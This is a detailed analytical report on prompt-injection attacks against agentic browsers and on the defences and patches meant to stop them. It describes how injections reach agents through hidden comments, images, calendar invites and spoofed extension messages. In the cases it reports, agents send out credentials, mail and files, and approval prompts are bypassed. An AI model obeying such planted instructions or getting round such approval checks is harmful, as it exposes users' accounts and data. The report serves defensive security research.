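A simpler safeguard is to take an ability away. Atlas's logged-out mode kept the agent from using the user's accounts, so an injection could not make it forward the user's email. The AI mode in Firefox is more limited. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it, the model received only the text of the page, in a fixed format, after the user pressed a summarise button. It could not click or type. An attacker might still have distorted the summary, but could not have made the agent send anything. With such limits, the agent can't do the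 errands people want an agentic browser for.

Google intends Chrome to create new read-only and read-writable lists of origins for each task. Parker calls these lists Agent Origin Sets. If a page contains a frame from an origin on neither list, Chrome does not show that frame to the model. Before the agent visits a new site, a separate gating function decides whether the site is relevant. Like the critic, this function is not exposed to untrusted web content.

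Chrome also restricts the addresses the agent can open. An attacker can steal data without making the agent submit a form or send a message. The agent only has to open an address on the attacker's server with the stolen text added to the end, and the server records that text as part of an ordinary page request. Chrome's software therefore blocks any address the model wrote itself unless the address is already known and public.

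Software can enforce the lists reliably, but a variant of the critic decides whether a new site is relevant. If it lets in the wrong site, the software will enforce the list with that site on it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Google has not explained how this variant judges relevance or how well it withstands malicious input. Even good lists don't stop an attack that stays on one permitted site, as the inbox attack does.

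Iqbal identifies another gap. Many websites load scripts from other companies, and those scripts can write text directly into the page. The browser treats that text as the site's own, and it isn't in a separate frame that Chrome could hide. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself.

### What the University of Washington study found

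Roesner and Kohlbrenner, at the University of Washington, assumed that some injections succeed and tested how much these limits would then prevent in existing browsers. They put small test pages on two separate domains and ran the same prompts by hand in the latest version of each browser, testing Atlas with agent mode on and off. One page stated that a fictional Alice liked cats, and pages or frames elsewhere contained other facts about her, so the agent's summaries showed which parts of a page had reached it. Other tests covered open tabs, hidden text, password fields, typing into pages and memory of earlier chats.

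The tests record only what each agent did, and it may be able to do more. A browser may ignore a frame because it has no access to it or because its model declined to use it. A cleverer prompt might change the result only in the second case.

Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet read frames from another origin and could type into a page, which is enough to carry data out. Atlas in agent mode and Claude in Chrome could also read passwords that appeared on screen as dots. Brave, Edge, Firefox and Atlas without agent mode did not read any frames.

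On Atlas, the researchers showed that a page could steal content from a site framed within it, and that a frame could steal content from the page around it, as a malicious advert might. The second attack is more worrying because many pages carry adverts, whereas a site can prevent the first by refusing to appear in other sites' frames.

Information also crossed between sites through the agents' memory, without any injection. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it listed seven from earlier chats and pages they had visited. An agent could similarly repeat a false bank telephone number from a phishing page long after it has lost track of the source.

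Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain an end-to-end prompt injection attack. The paper lists Anthropic and Perplexity as not having replied, but a later University of Washington news article says Perplexity declined.

OpenAI's objection has some merit. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try to devise sophisticated injections, and in their basic test of whether an agent obeys a page, the user told it to. They found no injection that worked on Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome or Comet. But their conclusion is about what happens once an injection succeeds, and OpenAI itself expects some to succeed. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, users made only harmless requests, and planted text still led agentic browsers to carry private data from one site to another. So the step that OpenAI found missing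 is realistic, and on Atlas, Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the theft itself. For the other three browsers, they showed that little besides the model's resistance to injection prevented the same theft, but did not establish how strong that resistance was.

### Tracking data and checking tool calls

Wang and colleagues also built a safeguard, SOPGuard, and added it to the open-source browser BrowserOS. SOPGuard labels whatever the agent reads with the origin of the page it came from, and the label carries over to anything new the agent writes using that material. Before the agent writes to a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin, and if they differ, it stops and asks the user. On the researchers' own benchmark, this cut unauthorised transfers between origins to zero. It added 2% to 6% to the running time, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

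SOPGuard also interrupts legitimate transfers, such as copying a recipe's ingredients into a shopping cart. It does not stop attacks within one site, because the labels match. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an injection that makes the agent post private account details in a public comment on the same website.

Other designs try to stop untrusted text from influencing the agent's decisions at all. Many build on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model with no tools reads that content instead. The privileged model uses placeholders to refer to what the quarantined model has read, so it can pass the content along without seeing it.

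CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, makes this stricter. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a special interpreter runs the program. Suppose the user asks the agent to find a client's address in some meeting notes and send the client a report. The program already contains the steps "find the address" and "send the report", so text in the notes cannot add a third step, but it could still supply a false address. CaMeL therefore tags every piece of data. Before an action goes ahead, the system uses the tags to check whether the sources of the data match the permitted recipients (Privacy Guides, *Trail of Bits Exposes Vulnerabilities in Agentic Browsers, Compares to Cross-Site Scripting*, 2026).

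Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and banking, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kinds CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but it used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. CaMeL's developers also showed that information can leak through side channels. For instance, an observer may learn something about private data from which steps the program takes, even if the data never leaves.

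Progent checks each of the agent's tool calls against a set of rules, without changing the agent itself. A rule might allow the agent to send email only to addresses inside the company. Narisetty and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The check is ordinary software, but a language model can write the rules, and a loose rule can allow harmful tool calls. For example, an agent that may email anyone in the company can still email the wrong colleague. Both sets of AgentDojo results come from a fixed collection of attacks, so they are weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who knows the rules and works around them.

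### Adapting these ideas to web pages

CaMeL and Progent suit agents whose tools have clear purposes, such as "send email". A browser agent mostly has generic tools such as "click", and a click may follow a link, make a purchase or delete an account, depending on the page. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) adds that CaMeL needs to plan every step in advance, which is hard when the next step depends on what a page turns out to contain. A safeguard needs information about the page to judge a click, and the page may include the attacker's text.

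SPIDES, developed largely at Microsoft, gets that knowledge from the people who run websites. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust. Those operators label parts of their pages with an integrity value I, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a set R of readers who may see the content. SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public. It also keeps a label for the agent's context, the material that the agent has seen so far. The software replaces a piece of content with a placeholder whenever

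(I_ctx = trusted and I = untrusted) or R_ctx ⊄ R

where I_ctx and R_ctx are the context's own integrity and readers. In words, it hides untrusted content from an agent that has so far seen only trusted content, and hides private content if the context is currently open to anyone outside that content's permitted readers.

If a shop's page shows a product name, a customer's review and the last digits of a saved card, the agent at first sees the name and two placeholders. It can ask to see the card details if it needs them, but after that it needs the user's approval to send data anywhere except the shop. It can also reveal the review, but its context then becomes untrusted, and it needs approval for any action that might affect the user's account on a trusted site. To avoid this, it can have an isolated model summarise the review into another placeholder.

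Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker could choose the model's response whenever it read untrusted content. SPIDES blocked every attack and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on which of five models it used. Under the same assumption, 53.2% to 73.2% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard.

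The perfect security score follows from the rules, so the test mainly confirms that the software applies them. The test pages were labelled correctly, but real websites don't supply these labels, and Iqbal notes that sites have been slow to adopt even established security measures. If the operator of a trusted site leaves something unlabelled, SPIDES treats it as trusted and public by default, so a shop that forgot to label its reviews would leave the agent exposed to them. SPIDES also assumes that the user has accounts only on trusted sites, and it works with text descriptions of pages, not screenshots.

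Prismata needs no help from website operators because it generates its own labels, using a language model whose input it restricts. A web page's code is a tree of nested elements, so a button might sit inside a menu inside a header. For each button, link or form field, Prismata shows the model only the user's task, the element itself and the chain of containers above it. Suppose a shopper asks for a bow tie, and a review contains text telling the agent to reset her password. The review is not in the chain above the account settings button, so the model evaluates that button without seeing the attack. It classifies the button as irrelevant to buying a bow tie, and Prismata disables it.

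Sometimes untrusted text does lie in the chain, as when a button sits inside a user's profile. Prismata deals with this by reading the chain from the top down. If it meets a heading such as "Reviews", it labels everything underneath as user content before the model reads any of it. Lower levels can lose privileges but never gain them. Prismata removes untrusted content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only. Each element e ends up with the stricter of the two decisions:

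cap(e, task) = min(cap_gate(e, task), cap_biba(e, task))

Here "cap" is what the agent may do with the element, "gate" is the check on whether the task needs it, and "biba" is the top-down reading, named after a 1977 model of data integrity.

Villa and Tan sampled more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content on over 1,500 popular websites and found that the two checks together left about 0.1% of the paths uncovered. On a set of test websites, Prismata cut the attackers' success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine. Even without the defense, this agent would not have been much use.

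Prismata's security argument shows that the attacker's text rarely reaches the model that assigns the labels, but not that the labels are always correct, because the model can misjudge a button even when no attacker is involved. The design also assumes that the website is honest.

Iqbal's system, INTACT, avoids some of this guesswork by recording which script created or changed each element as the page loads. It then shows the model one element at a time, so an advert's text can't affect the decision about the checkout button. On 1,091 real pages, 12.8% of attacks got past its planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one, and the most those attacks could do was trigger a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks. INTACT treats whatever the website itself delivers as trusted and does not cover attacks that span several pages.

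SPIDES, Prismata and INTACT are research prototypes, and their developers tested them on different pages with different attacks, so the results can't be used to rank them. The results do suggest that an agent can still be useful under strong limits, at least when labels are accurate or the system can infer them.

### Which actions a safeguard can rule out

This kind of guarantee covers a stated kind of action and holds only under certain assumptions. It does not prevent attacks that work within the task. If a user asks an agent to buy the best-reviewed kettle, fake reviews can lead it to buy a bad one without breaking any of Prismata's rules, as Villa and Tan acknowledge. The table leaves out such attacks.

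| Effect | Safeguard | What it does | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the chance of success | Adversarial training | Makes the agent more likely to ignore planted instructions | The attack resembles those used in training |
| | Page classifiers, such as BrowseSafe | Catch many injections before the agent acts on them | The classifier recognises the attack and responds in time |
| | Action checks, such as Chrome's critic | Veto many actions that do not serve the request | The harmful action looks out of place |
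| | Confirmations that a model decides to request | Give the user a chance to stop the action | The model recognises the risk, and the user reads the prompt |
| Rules out a stated class of action | Confirmations that software always requires | No listed action without the user's approval | The list covers the action; the user may still approve a harmful one |
| | Logged-out mode | No actions through the user's accounts | The user does not log in during the task |
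| | Fixed limits on sites and tools | No use of anything outside the limits | The software checks every action, and the agent cannot change the limits |
| | Chrome's origin sets, in the full design | No reading or acting on sites outside the lists | The gating function admits only relevant sites, and the browser knows where content came from |
| | SOPGuard | No transfer between origins without approval | Labels stay with the data, and the user judges each request well |
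| | CaMeL | No steps added by untrusted text; no data sent to recipients its tags forbid | The user's request, the tags and the rules are sound; side channels remain |
| | Progent | No tool calls outside the rules | The rules are tight enough, even if a model wrote them |
| | SPIDES | No consequential action under untrusted influence, and no data sent to unauthorised sites, without approval | Operators label pages correctly, and the user has accounts only on sites that deserve trust |
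| | Prismata | No action on page elements that its labels put out of reach | The model labels elements correctly, the attacker's text does not reach it, and the website is honest |

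## What counts as fixing a prompt-injection vulnerability

After a company patches an attack that a researcher reported, either of them may call the problem fixed. They may mean that the reported attack no longer works, that variants of it no longer work, or that the underlying weakness is gone, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

It is fairly easy to check whether the reported attack still works by rerunning it on the patched version. Testers should preferably do this many times, because an injection may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. But even if the patch stops the reported attack every time, that is weak evidence that it stops others, since the patch may only recognise the wording in the report.

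Testing variants takes more work because testers have to reword the instructions, hide them somewhere else or find another way to the same data. They can never try everything. One working variant refutes the claim, but if testers find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they searched.

To show that a weakness is gone, a company has to identify it and change the design so that attackers can't exploit it. Parameterised queries did this for SQL injection, but nobody has an equivalent for prompt injection as a whole. A weakness can also be narrower, such as the agent's access to files on the user's computer, which ordinary software can remove. Whether a company has fixed a weakness therefore depends partly on how broadly you describe it, and companies and researchers don't always describe it the same way.

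### Comet's summarise function

Chaikin and Sahib hid instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. When a user opened the page and asked Comet to summarise it, the agent read the comment and followed the instructions without further input from the user. It looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account and requested a login code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, read the code, and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. An attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

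They argue that the same method could reach banks and company systems, but they demonstrated access only to the mailbox and the Perplexity account.

Brave's team reported the attack on 25 July 2025, the day they discovered it. Perplexity acknowledged the report and shipped a patch on 27 July. The next day, Brave's team tested again, found the patch incomplete and sent Perplexity more details. On 11 August they gave a week's notice that they would publish. In their final test, on 13 August, the vulnerability appeared to be patched, and they published on 20 August. They later added a note to the post saying that further testing had shown Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here", and that they had reported it again.

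On 13 August, the evidence supported only the narrowest claim, that the reported attack had stopped working. About a week later, Brave's own testers had disproved any broader claim. The phrase "the kind of attack" suggests that they had found a variant, but they did not describe it, and they either did not know or did not publish what Perplexity had changed. Alternatively, the original attack may still have worked some of the time. Perplexity responded to the first report within two days. Chaikin and Sahib list no response to the last one, though Perplexity may have sent one.

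In October, Brave published an attack that used a different input. Comet lets users screenshot a website and ask questions about it. The researchers hid instructions in an image as faint blue text on a yellow background, which a person would probably overlook. Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model with the user's question. A filter that checks only a page's text would miss these instructions. Brave reported the attack on 1 October, gave notice of publication the next day and published on 21 October. Its timeline lists no fix, so Comet users had no assurance at that point that Perplexity had dealt with the attack.

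The screenshot attack is a variant in the sense used here because it exploits the same weakness by another route. Brave traced both of its attacks to a failure to separate the user's input from web content while letting the browser take powerful actions. Trail of Bits, which audited Comet before launch, had likewise traced its findings to the system's failure to treat external content as untrusted. Even if the August patch blocked every attack through hidden page text, it could still have left the screenshot route open.

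Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the weakness as missing isolation. Its researchers attacked several agentic browsers and compared the results to two old web attacks, cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs code inside someone else's website, and cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request using the visitor's login. Web developers spent years building defences against both. If this diagnosis is right, a patch that detects more injections leaves the weakness in place, and removing the weakness would require separating what the agent reads from what it can do.

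### A hard limit that leaked

Perplexity did try a limit of that kind after a later report, Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, which describes an attack on Comet that began with a calendar invitation. The visible part looked like an ordinary job interview, and the instructions to the agent came after a long stretch of blank lines. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent went to the attacker's website, where further instructions led it to search the user's computer for a file of credentials. It then sent the contents to the attacker inside a web address. In one version, Comet showed a warning only after it had sent the data.

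Zenity reported this on 22 October 2025. Perplexity classified it as critical and shipped a patch on 23 January 2026. The patch changed the browser's code so that the agent could not open local files at all, whatever instructions it had read. Perplexity did this instead of training the model to better resist malicious instructions. Zenity Labs praised this system-level safeguard, which addressed a narrow weakness.

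Four days later, the same researchers found that they could get around it by writing the file's address in a different form. Perplexity shipped a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity Labs confirmed on 13 February that it worked. *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, a later Zenity page on its wider research, describes another bypass, which got past the filter with an addition to the end of the address. Zenity gives no date for this bypass, but the February timeline mentions only the first one, so it probably came after the 11 February patch. Zenity reported it too, but has not published whether Perplexity fixed it.

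Zenity concludes that each fix closed the exact route in the report and missed the underlying behaviour. That is true of the agent's willingness to follow a stranger's instructions, which neither patch changed, but it is a little too harsh as a judgement of the limit on opening files. Both bypasses suggest that the filter judged an address by how it was written rather than where it led, a mistake engineers can correct and test for automatically. Even though the filter has been bypassed twice, it still helps, because an attacker can no longer persuade the agent to open a file by rewording a request.

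In March 2026, Help Net Security reported in *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* that Perplexity had "addressed the underlying browser-side agent execution issue" before Zenity published. That claim goes further than Zenity's timeline, which shows only that in mid-February the agent could not reach local files by the routes Zenity had tried.

### A patch that held

Outside researchers have also tested a patch to Claude in Chrome and found that it worked. *ShadowPrompt*, from Koi, a firm that helps companies monitor browser extensions, describes a flaw that let any website give Claude instructions as if the user had typed them. The extension accepted messages from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, so that the site could start an introductory demonstration. One type of message contained a prompt, which the extension passed directly to Claude.

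The extension also accepted these messages from every subdomain of claude.ai. One subdomain hosted human-verification software from an outside company, Arkose Labs. Koi found an old version still online with a flaw that let other websites run code in it. A hostile page could load that version in an invisible frame and use it to send Claude a prompt, without the victim doing anything beyond visiting the page.

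Koi reported this on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic changed the extension to accept messages only from claude.ai itself. Koi tested the new version three days later, and its attack failed. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January, then reopened it two days later because people with older versions of the extension were exposed as long as the faulty component stayed online. Arkose Labs fixed the component on 19 February. Koi retested everything on 24 February and found all the issues resolved.

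This result deserves as much weight as the failed patches, because the fix did more than block the reported attack. The new rule did not depend on what the message said, so rewording the prompt could not defeat it. It also blocked every other subdomain, including any with a similar flaw that Koi had not found. Anthropic did not consider the problem solved until people who had not updated were safe too. The two later attacks on this messaging route, by the security firms LayerX and Manifold, required a malicious extension already installed in the victim's browser, whereas the earlier attack only required the victim to visit a malicious website.

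But Koi had pointed out that the extension passed on whatever prompt such a message contained. Anthropic had narrowed the list of senders without changing that. Whether the weakness was fixed therefore depends on how it is described, because arbitrary websites could no longer send Claude a prompt, but the extension still trusted any script that ran on claude.ai.

### ClaudeBleed and version 1.0.70

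An ordinary browser extension can run its own script inside a web page as if it were part of the page. LayerX built an extension that did this on claude.ai and sent the same type of message that Koi had used. Claude in Chrome checked that the message came from claude.ai, but not which script there had sent it, so it acted on the message. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed.

In LayerX's demonstrations, Claude shared a file from the user's Google Drive with an outsider, sent an email, and copied source code from a private GitHub repository. It also sent a summary of the user's last five emails to an external address and then deleted the sent message. Claude asked for approval before sensitive actions, but the attacking script could give that approval by repeatedly replying yes. Claude refused to share some files that belonged to an organisation, but LayerX got past this by changing the labels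 on the page so that the share button appeared to do something harmless.

LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that the report duplicated an earlier one, and that "a fix that removes the affected message handler" would ship in an upcoming release. The handler is the part of the extension that receives these messages, so removing it would have closed the route that both Koi and LayerX had used.

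Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, still contained the handler, according to LayerX. Instead of removing it, Anthropic had added an approval step in the extension's side panel, where other extensions cannot click. LayerX accepted that this blocked its original attack in the default mode, "Ask before acting", but found two ways around it. Users who had chosen the other mode, "Act without asking", never got the approval request. A malicious extension could also open a separate side panel that behaved as if the user had chosen that mode. Users are supposed to choose the mode themselves, from a menu beside the chat box, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

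CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reported that the new approvals made the flaw harder to exploit but that LayerX could still take over the agent in some scenarios. By LayerX's account, then, the patch did not stop even the reported attack for users who had turned approvals off. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

Anthropic restricted the messages further that month, so that the extension would start only nine fixed tasks rather than pass on any prompt. Three were practice exercises, three worked with DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. The Hacker News, a security news site, called this a real improvement because a hostile script could no longer put its own words into Claude's instructions.

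### Manifold's two reports

On 21 May, Manifold Security reported two more problems, in version 1.0.72. A script on claude.ai could still start any of the nine tasks by faking a click on a button. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension did not check the mark. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10. With "Act without asking" on, the task ran at once, and Manifold rated the severity 9.6.

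The second problem was less urgent. The side panel opened with approvals already off if its internal address contained a particular setting. A red banner warned the user, but only once the session was running. Only the extension could create such an address, so an attacker would need another flaw to exploit this one.

Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and then closed them, for reasons reported by The Hacker News. Anthropic closed the report on fake clicks because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It closed the other as informative, a label for reports that need no fix, because the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had asked it to run unattended. Yet Anthropic marked its internal report on the underlying problem as resolved before 9 June. When Manifold checked version 1.0.80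 on 7 July, the relevant code was identical to the code it had reported in May.

The Hacker News checked Manifold's findings by downloading version 1.0.80 and going through all 90 of its code bundles, and it found both problems. It found no advisory from Anthropic and no entry for either problem in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. As of 14 July there was no patch. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that Anthropic had changed what a script could ask for without changing who could make the request.

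Labels such as "duplicate", "informative" and "resolved" describe what a company has done with a report. Users can't infer from them whether the product is safe. Anthropic may have decided in June that the remaining risk was acceptable, or it may have been planning a larger change, and outsiders couldn't tell which.

The severity of the remaining risk is also debatable. A fake click could make Claude start reading someone's mail, but The Hacker News describes no step that would then send the mail to the attacker. In May, LayerX's extension could specify exactly where Claude should send it. Anthropic had considerably reduced the danger but had not removed the weakness.

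Whether it has done so since is unclear. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) dates the extension's general release to late August. Borah's *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (2026) stated on 4 September that ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed were both closed. Koi's retest supports the claim about ShadowPrompt. For ClaudeBleed, Borah cites no release or test later than the failed patch in May and does not mention Manifold's findings.

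The answer matters more now that a classifier approves routine actions by default. In July, a fake click could not give access to the mailbox without the user's approval. If a script can still fake the request, reading the mail will match that request, and the classifier may allow it. Nobody has published a test of this.

### A failure that training cannot cure

ClaudeBleed and Manifold's fake click are mainly conventional security failures, because the command arrived through the channel that the extension reserves for the user. In an ordinary prompt injection, the attacker's text arrives as part of a page, and a model can be trained not to follow it. Even a model that ignored every instruction on web pages would have followed these commands, because it is designed to follow the user's requests. Manifold's attack worked the same way with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Fable models in the side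 panel.

LayerX calls Claude a confused deputy in this attack, as David C called language models in general, but engineers can fix this case because the fault lies in ordinary software that failed to check who was giving the orders. LayerX recommends that the extension require proof of a message's sender, and that each approval apply to one specific action and work only once. Ax Sharma, Manifold's head of research, thought one extra line of code would stop the fake clicks, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*. That would block Manifold's attack, but the extension would still trust whatever runs on claude.ai in other ways.

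The two kinds of failure overlap. LayerX deceived the model by changing the labels on a page to disguise the sharing button, and a more careful model might have noticed. Manifold classified the fake click as indirect prompt injection, though the attacker plants no text for the agent to read.

Chrome normally limits what each extension can reach, but these attacks let an extension that could touch only claude.ai use Claude to get into the user's mail and files. That weakens one possible defence of Anthropic, which is that someone who has installed a malicious extension is in trouble anyway. The extension also may not have been malicious when the user installed it, because an attacker can take over a legitimate one and send out a bad update.

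A similar failure occurred in another Anthropic product. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes a test of Dispatch, which sends tasks from a phone to the Claude application on a computer. Researchers at Forever Security found that a script on claude.ai could send tasks too. They told Claude to install an unfamiliar software package. Claude did not proceed at first, but did after a follow-up message that also seemed to come from the user. The approval requests appeared on the web page that the script controlled, so the script clicked "Allow". The package then ran code that, in the test, only opened the computer's calculator.

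Claude sensibly hesitated, but this didn't stop the attack because the attacker could impersonate the user. Forever Security reported the problem on 14 May. It says Anthropic accepted the report as valid, closed it as a duplicate of an internal finding, and said in October that it would retire Dispatch. The attack still worked in early November.

Retiring Dispatch would stop attacks through it. But researchers at Forever Security object that Anthropic is keeping its underlying design, and say that Cowork sessions allow the same attack. That could affect browser users, because conversations in the Chrome extension are now Cowork sessions. Forever Security has not yet published a test of Cowork to support this claim.

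### Reports with no agreed outcome

Other reports say less about whether a patch worked. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, June 2026) describes a LayerX attack called BioShocking, in which a web page presented a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers. Once an agent had accepted that the usual rules did not apply, the page sent it to the user's GitHub repository and told it to copy out login credentials. All six agents that LayerX tested did so, including Atlas, Comet and Claude in Chrome, though the file in the test contained nothing sensitive.

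LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, that Perplexity closed the report without acting, and that Anthropic's patch failed. Three smaller companies did not reply. LayerX had no obvious reason to credit OpenAI with a fix that did not work, so its statement is reasonable evidence that its puzzle stopped working in Atlas. The statement is not evidence about other games or stories that might have the same effect, and nobody can test those on Atlas now that it is gone. Mascellino does not report whether the original puzzle still worked after Anthropic's patch or LayerX had to alter it.

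PleaseFix is harder still to call fixed, because the name covers a whole class of attacks. Zenity introduced it in March 2026 with its work on Comet. In August, Zenity presented attacks on five products at the Black Hat security conference, as Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reported. In the attack on Claude in Chrome, a user asked the agent to summarize an inbox that contained a malicious email. According to Zenity, the agent copied the user's Gmail, shared their Google Drive and helped the attacker take over their Slack, X and Claude accounts, even in "Ask before acting" mode.

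This attack reached the agent through an email, so checking who sent a command would not have prevented it. Zenity says it reported its findings to all five companies, but the only fix it describes is Perplexity's limit on local files. Zenity uses the name PleaseFix for any case where an agent treats untrusted content as instructions, so a company could repair every flaw in these demonstrations without fixing PleaseFix.

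LayerX reported in October 2025 that an attacker could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, where they could affect a user's later sessions in Atlas. OpenAI could not reproduce the attack, and the two sides did not agree that there was anything to fix. The report may have been wrong, its steps may have been incomplete, or some other change may have removed the flaw before OpenAI looked. Unless both sides can reproduce an attack, a retest cannot show whether a patch fixed it.

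### The interests of those who report flaws

Nearly all of these reports come from organisations that stand to gain from them. Brave makes a competing browser. Koi, LayerX, Zenity and Forever Security sell security products, and some of their reports end by inviting the reader to book a demonstration. Malwarebytes closes its article on Claude with an advertisement for its browser add-on. Borah works for Akto, which sells protection for AI agents.

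These interests are a good reason to discount claims about how serious a flaw is. LayerX makes its attack sound almost effortless by stressing that its extension needed no special permissions, but the extension still had to run a script on claude.ai, and The Hacker News advises users to check for extensions with permission to read or change data there. Broad conclusions, such as Zenity's that almost any limit can be bypassed, also suit companies that sell an extra layer of protection. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but criminals may not be using it. Forever Security, for example, reported no real attacks through Dispatch.

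A reporter's interests can also affect when it discloses a flaw. Brave, which competes with Perplexity, published its first attack on Comet 26 days after reporting it, and its screenshot attack after 20. Zenity gave Perplexity 90 days and extended that to 120 when the first patch failed. A competitor gains if the public learns of a flaw before it is fixed. But the first two-day patch had already proved incomplete, and Comet's users had an interest in knowing that. Brave also held back its findings on another rival, Opera Neon, when asked to.

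An attack can be real even if the researchers who reported it had a commercial motive. Perplexity rated Zenity's report critical, and Anthropic did not dispute that ClaudeBleed was real. Some of the researchers' statements also went against their own interests. Koi reported that the patch for ShadowPrompt held and complimented Anthropic's security team, and Zenity praised Perplexity's first limit on file access. Browser makers have interests too, so a report marked "resolved" deserves the same scrutiny as an alarming press release.

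Published attacks are also a selective record, because researchers rarely write about failing to break an agent. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how often a safeguard holds and a poor basis for comparing products. Claude in Chrome attracted several reports in 2026, but that may be partly because anyone can download an extension and read its code.

News coverage confirms less than it seems to. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* attributes its account of ClaudeBleed to LayerX and describes no test of its own. The outside expert CyberScoop quoted was Manifold's Sharma, whose firm that same month reported two flaws it had found in the extension. The Hacker News did much more by inspecting version 1.0.80 itself. Outsiders can do that only when the flaw is in software they can obtain. Brave could not tell how Comet extracted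 text from screenshots because Perplexity does not publish the browser's code. People outside a company also cannot inspect its retrained model to see whether it will resist the next injection.

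## What "battle-tested" means and why a patch alone does not show it

On the day OpenAI launched Atlas, Willison (2025) wrote that he would not trust any agentic browser until security researchers had given these products "a very thorough beating". He also complained that Atlas's main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent at all times. Stuckey's statement the next day gave researchers a better idea of what they would be attacking, but it couldn't show how well the safeguards would withstand attacks.

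Taken literally, Willison's condition requires only that security researchers test a product hard. Trail of Bits, Brave, Zenity and others have done this to Comet, and several of its safeguards failed. Willison presumably meant that a product should also withstand that testing, and a definition of "battle-tested" has to include this.

### What the term requires

A safeguard is battle-tested when a named version of it has withstood repeated, published attempts by skilled attackers who knew how it worked and had reason to break it.

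The version tested matters because these products change. A test of Claude in Chrome run before a classifier began handling routine approvals is poor evidence about the current version.

To judge whether a safeguard withstood attacks, we need to know what the attackers were trying to do. A model-level safeguard will let some attacks through, and it may do much better against one goal than another. For example, an agent might almost never send money for an attacker but often repeat an attacker's false claim in a summary. Anyone who calls a safeguard battle-tested should state the attackers' goal and how often they reached it.

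A single failed attack proves little, since the attacker may have been careless or unlucky. Attacks also have to be made public, including the failed ones, or nobody else can judge how hard the attackers tried. Researchers seldom write up failed attacks, so this standard is hard to meet even for a good safeguard.

People testing a safeguard need to know how it works, because real attackers may find out by downloading an extension and reading its code, or by buying a subscription and experimenting. The testers also need a reason to persist, such as the rewards Google offers for serious breaches in Chrome's agent.

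People often treat weaker terms as synonyms for "battle-tested." OpenAI tested Atlas before launch, but outsiders cannot tell from a figure of thousands of hours what the testers tried or how often they succeeded. "Patched" means only that a company shipped a change after a report, and Perplexity's first patch for Comet was incomplete. Most users of a widely used browser will never attack it. "No known incidents" means that nobody has publicly reported harm from a real attack. Forever Security reported none through Dispatch, even though Dispatch was vulnerable.

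### Why passing known attacks is weak evidence

Rerunning a reported attack against a patch is a static test, and so is running a collection of older attacks, because nobody chose them with the new patch in mind. A patch that passes resists known attacks, but as Comet's incomplete patches showed, that gives little reason to expect it to stop new ones.

Static tests are still useful because they are cheap to run, anyone can repeat them, and they let testers compare products or notice when an update has brought back an old fault. If a safeguard fails a static test, testers don't need a more elaborate one.

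The argument also applies less to a patch like Anthropic's fix for ShadowPrompt, which did not depend on a model recognising the attack.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker starts with some knowledge of the safeguard, tries an attack, studies why it failed and revises it. This continues until the attack works or the agreed number of attempts runs out.

### What happened when attackers adapted

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested twelve defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, a user tries to talk a model out of its own rules. Nasr's team searched for attacks using mathematical optimisation, reinforcement learning, random search and human-guided exploration, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

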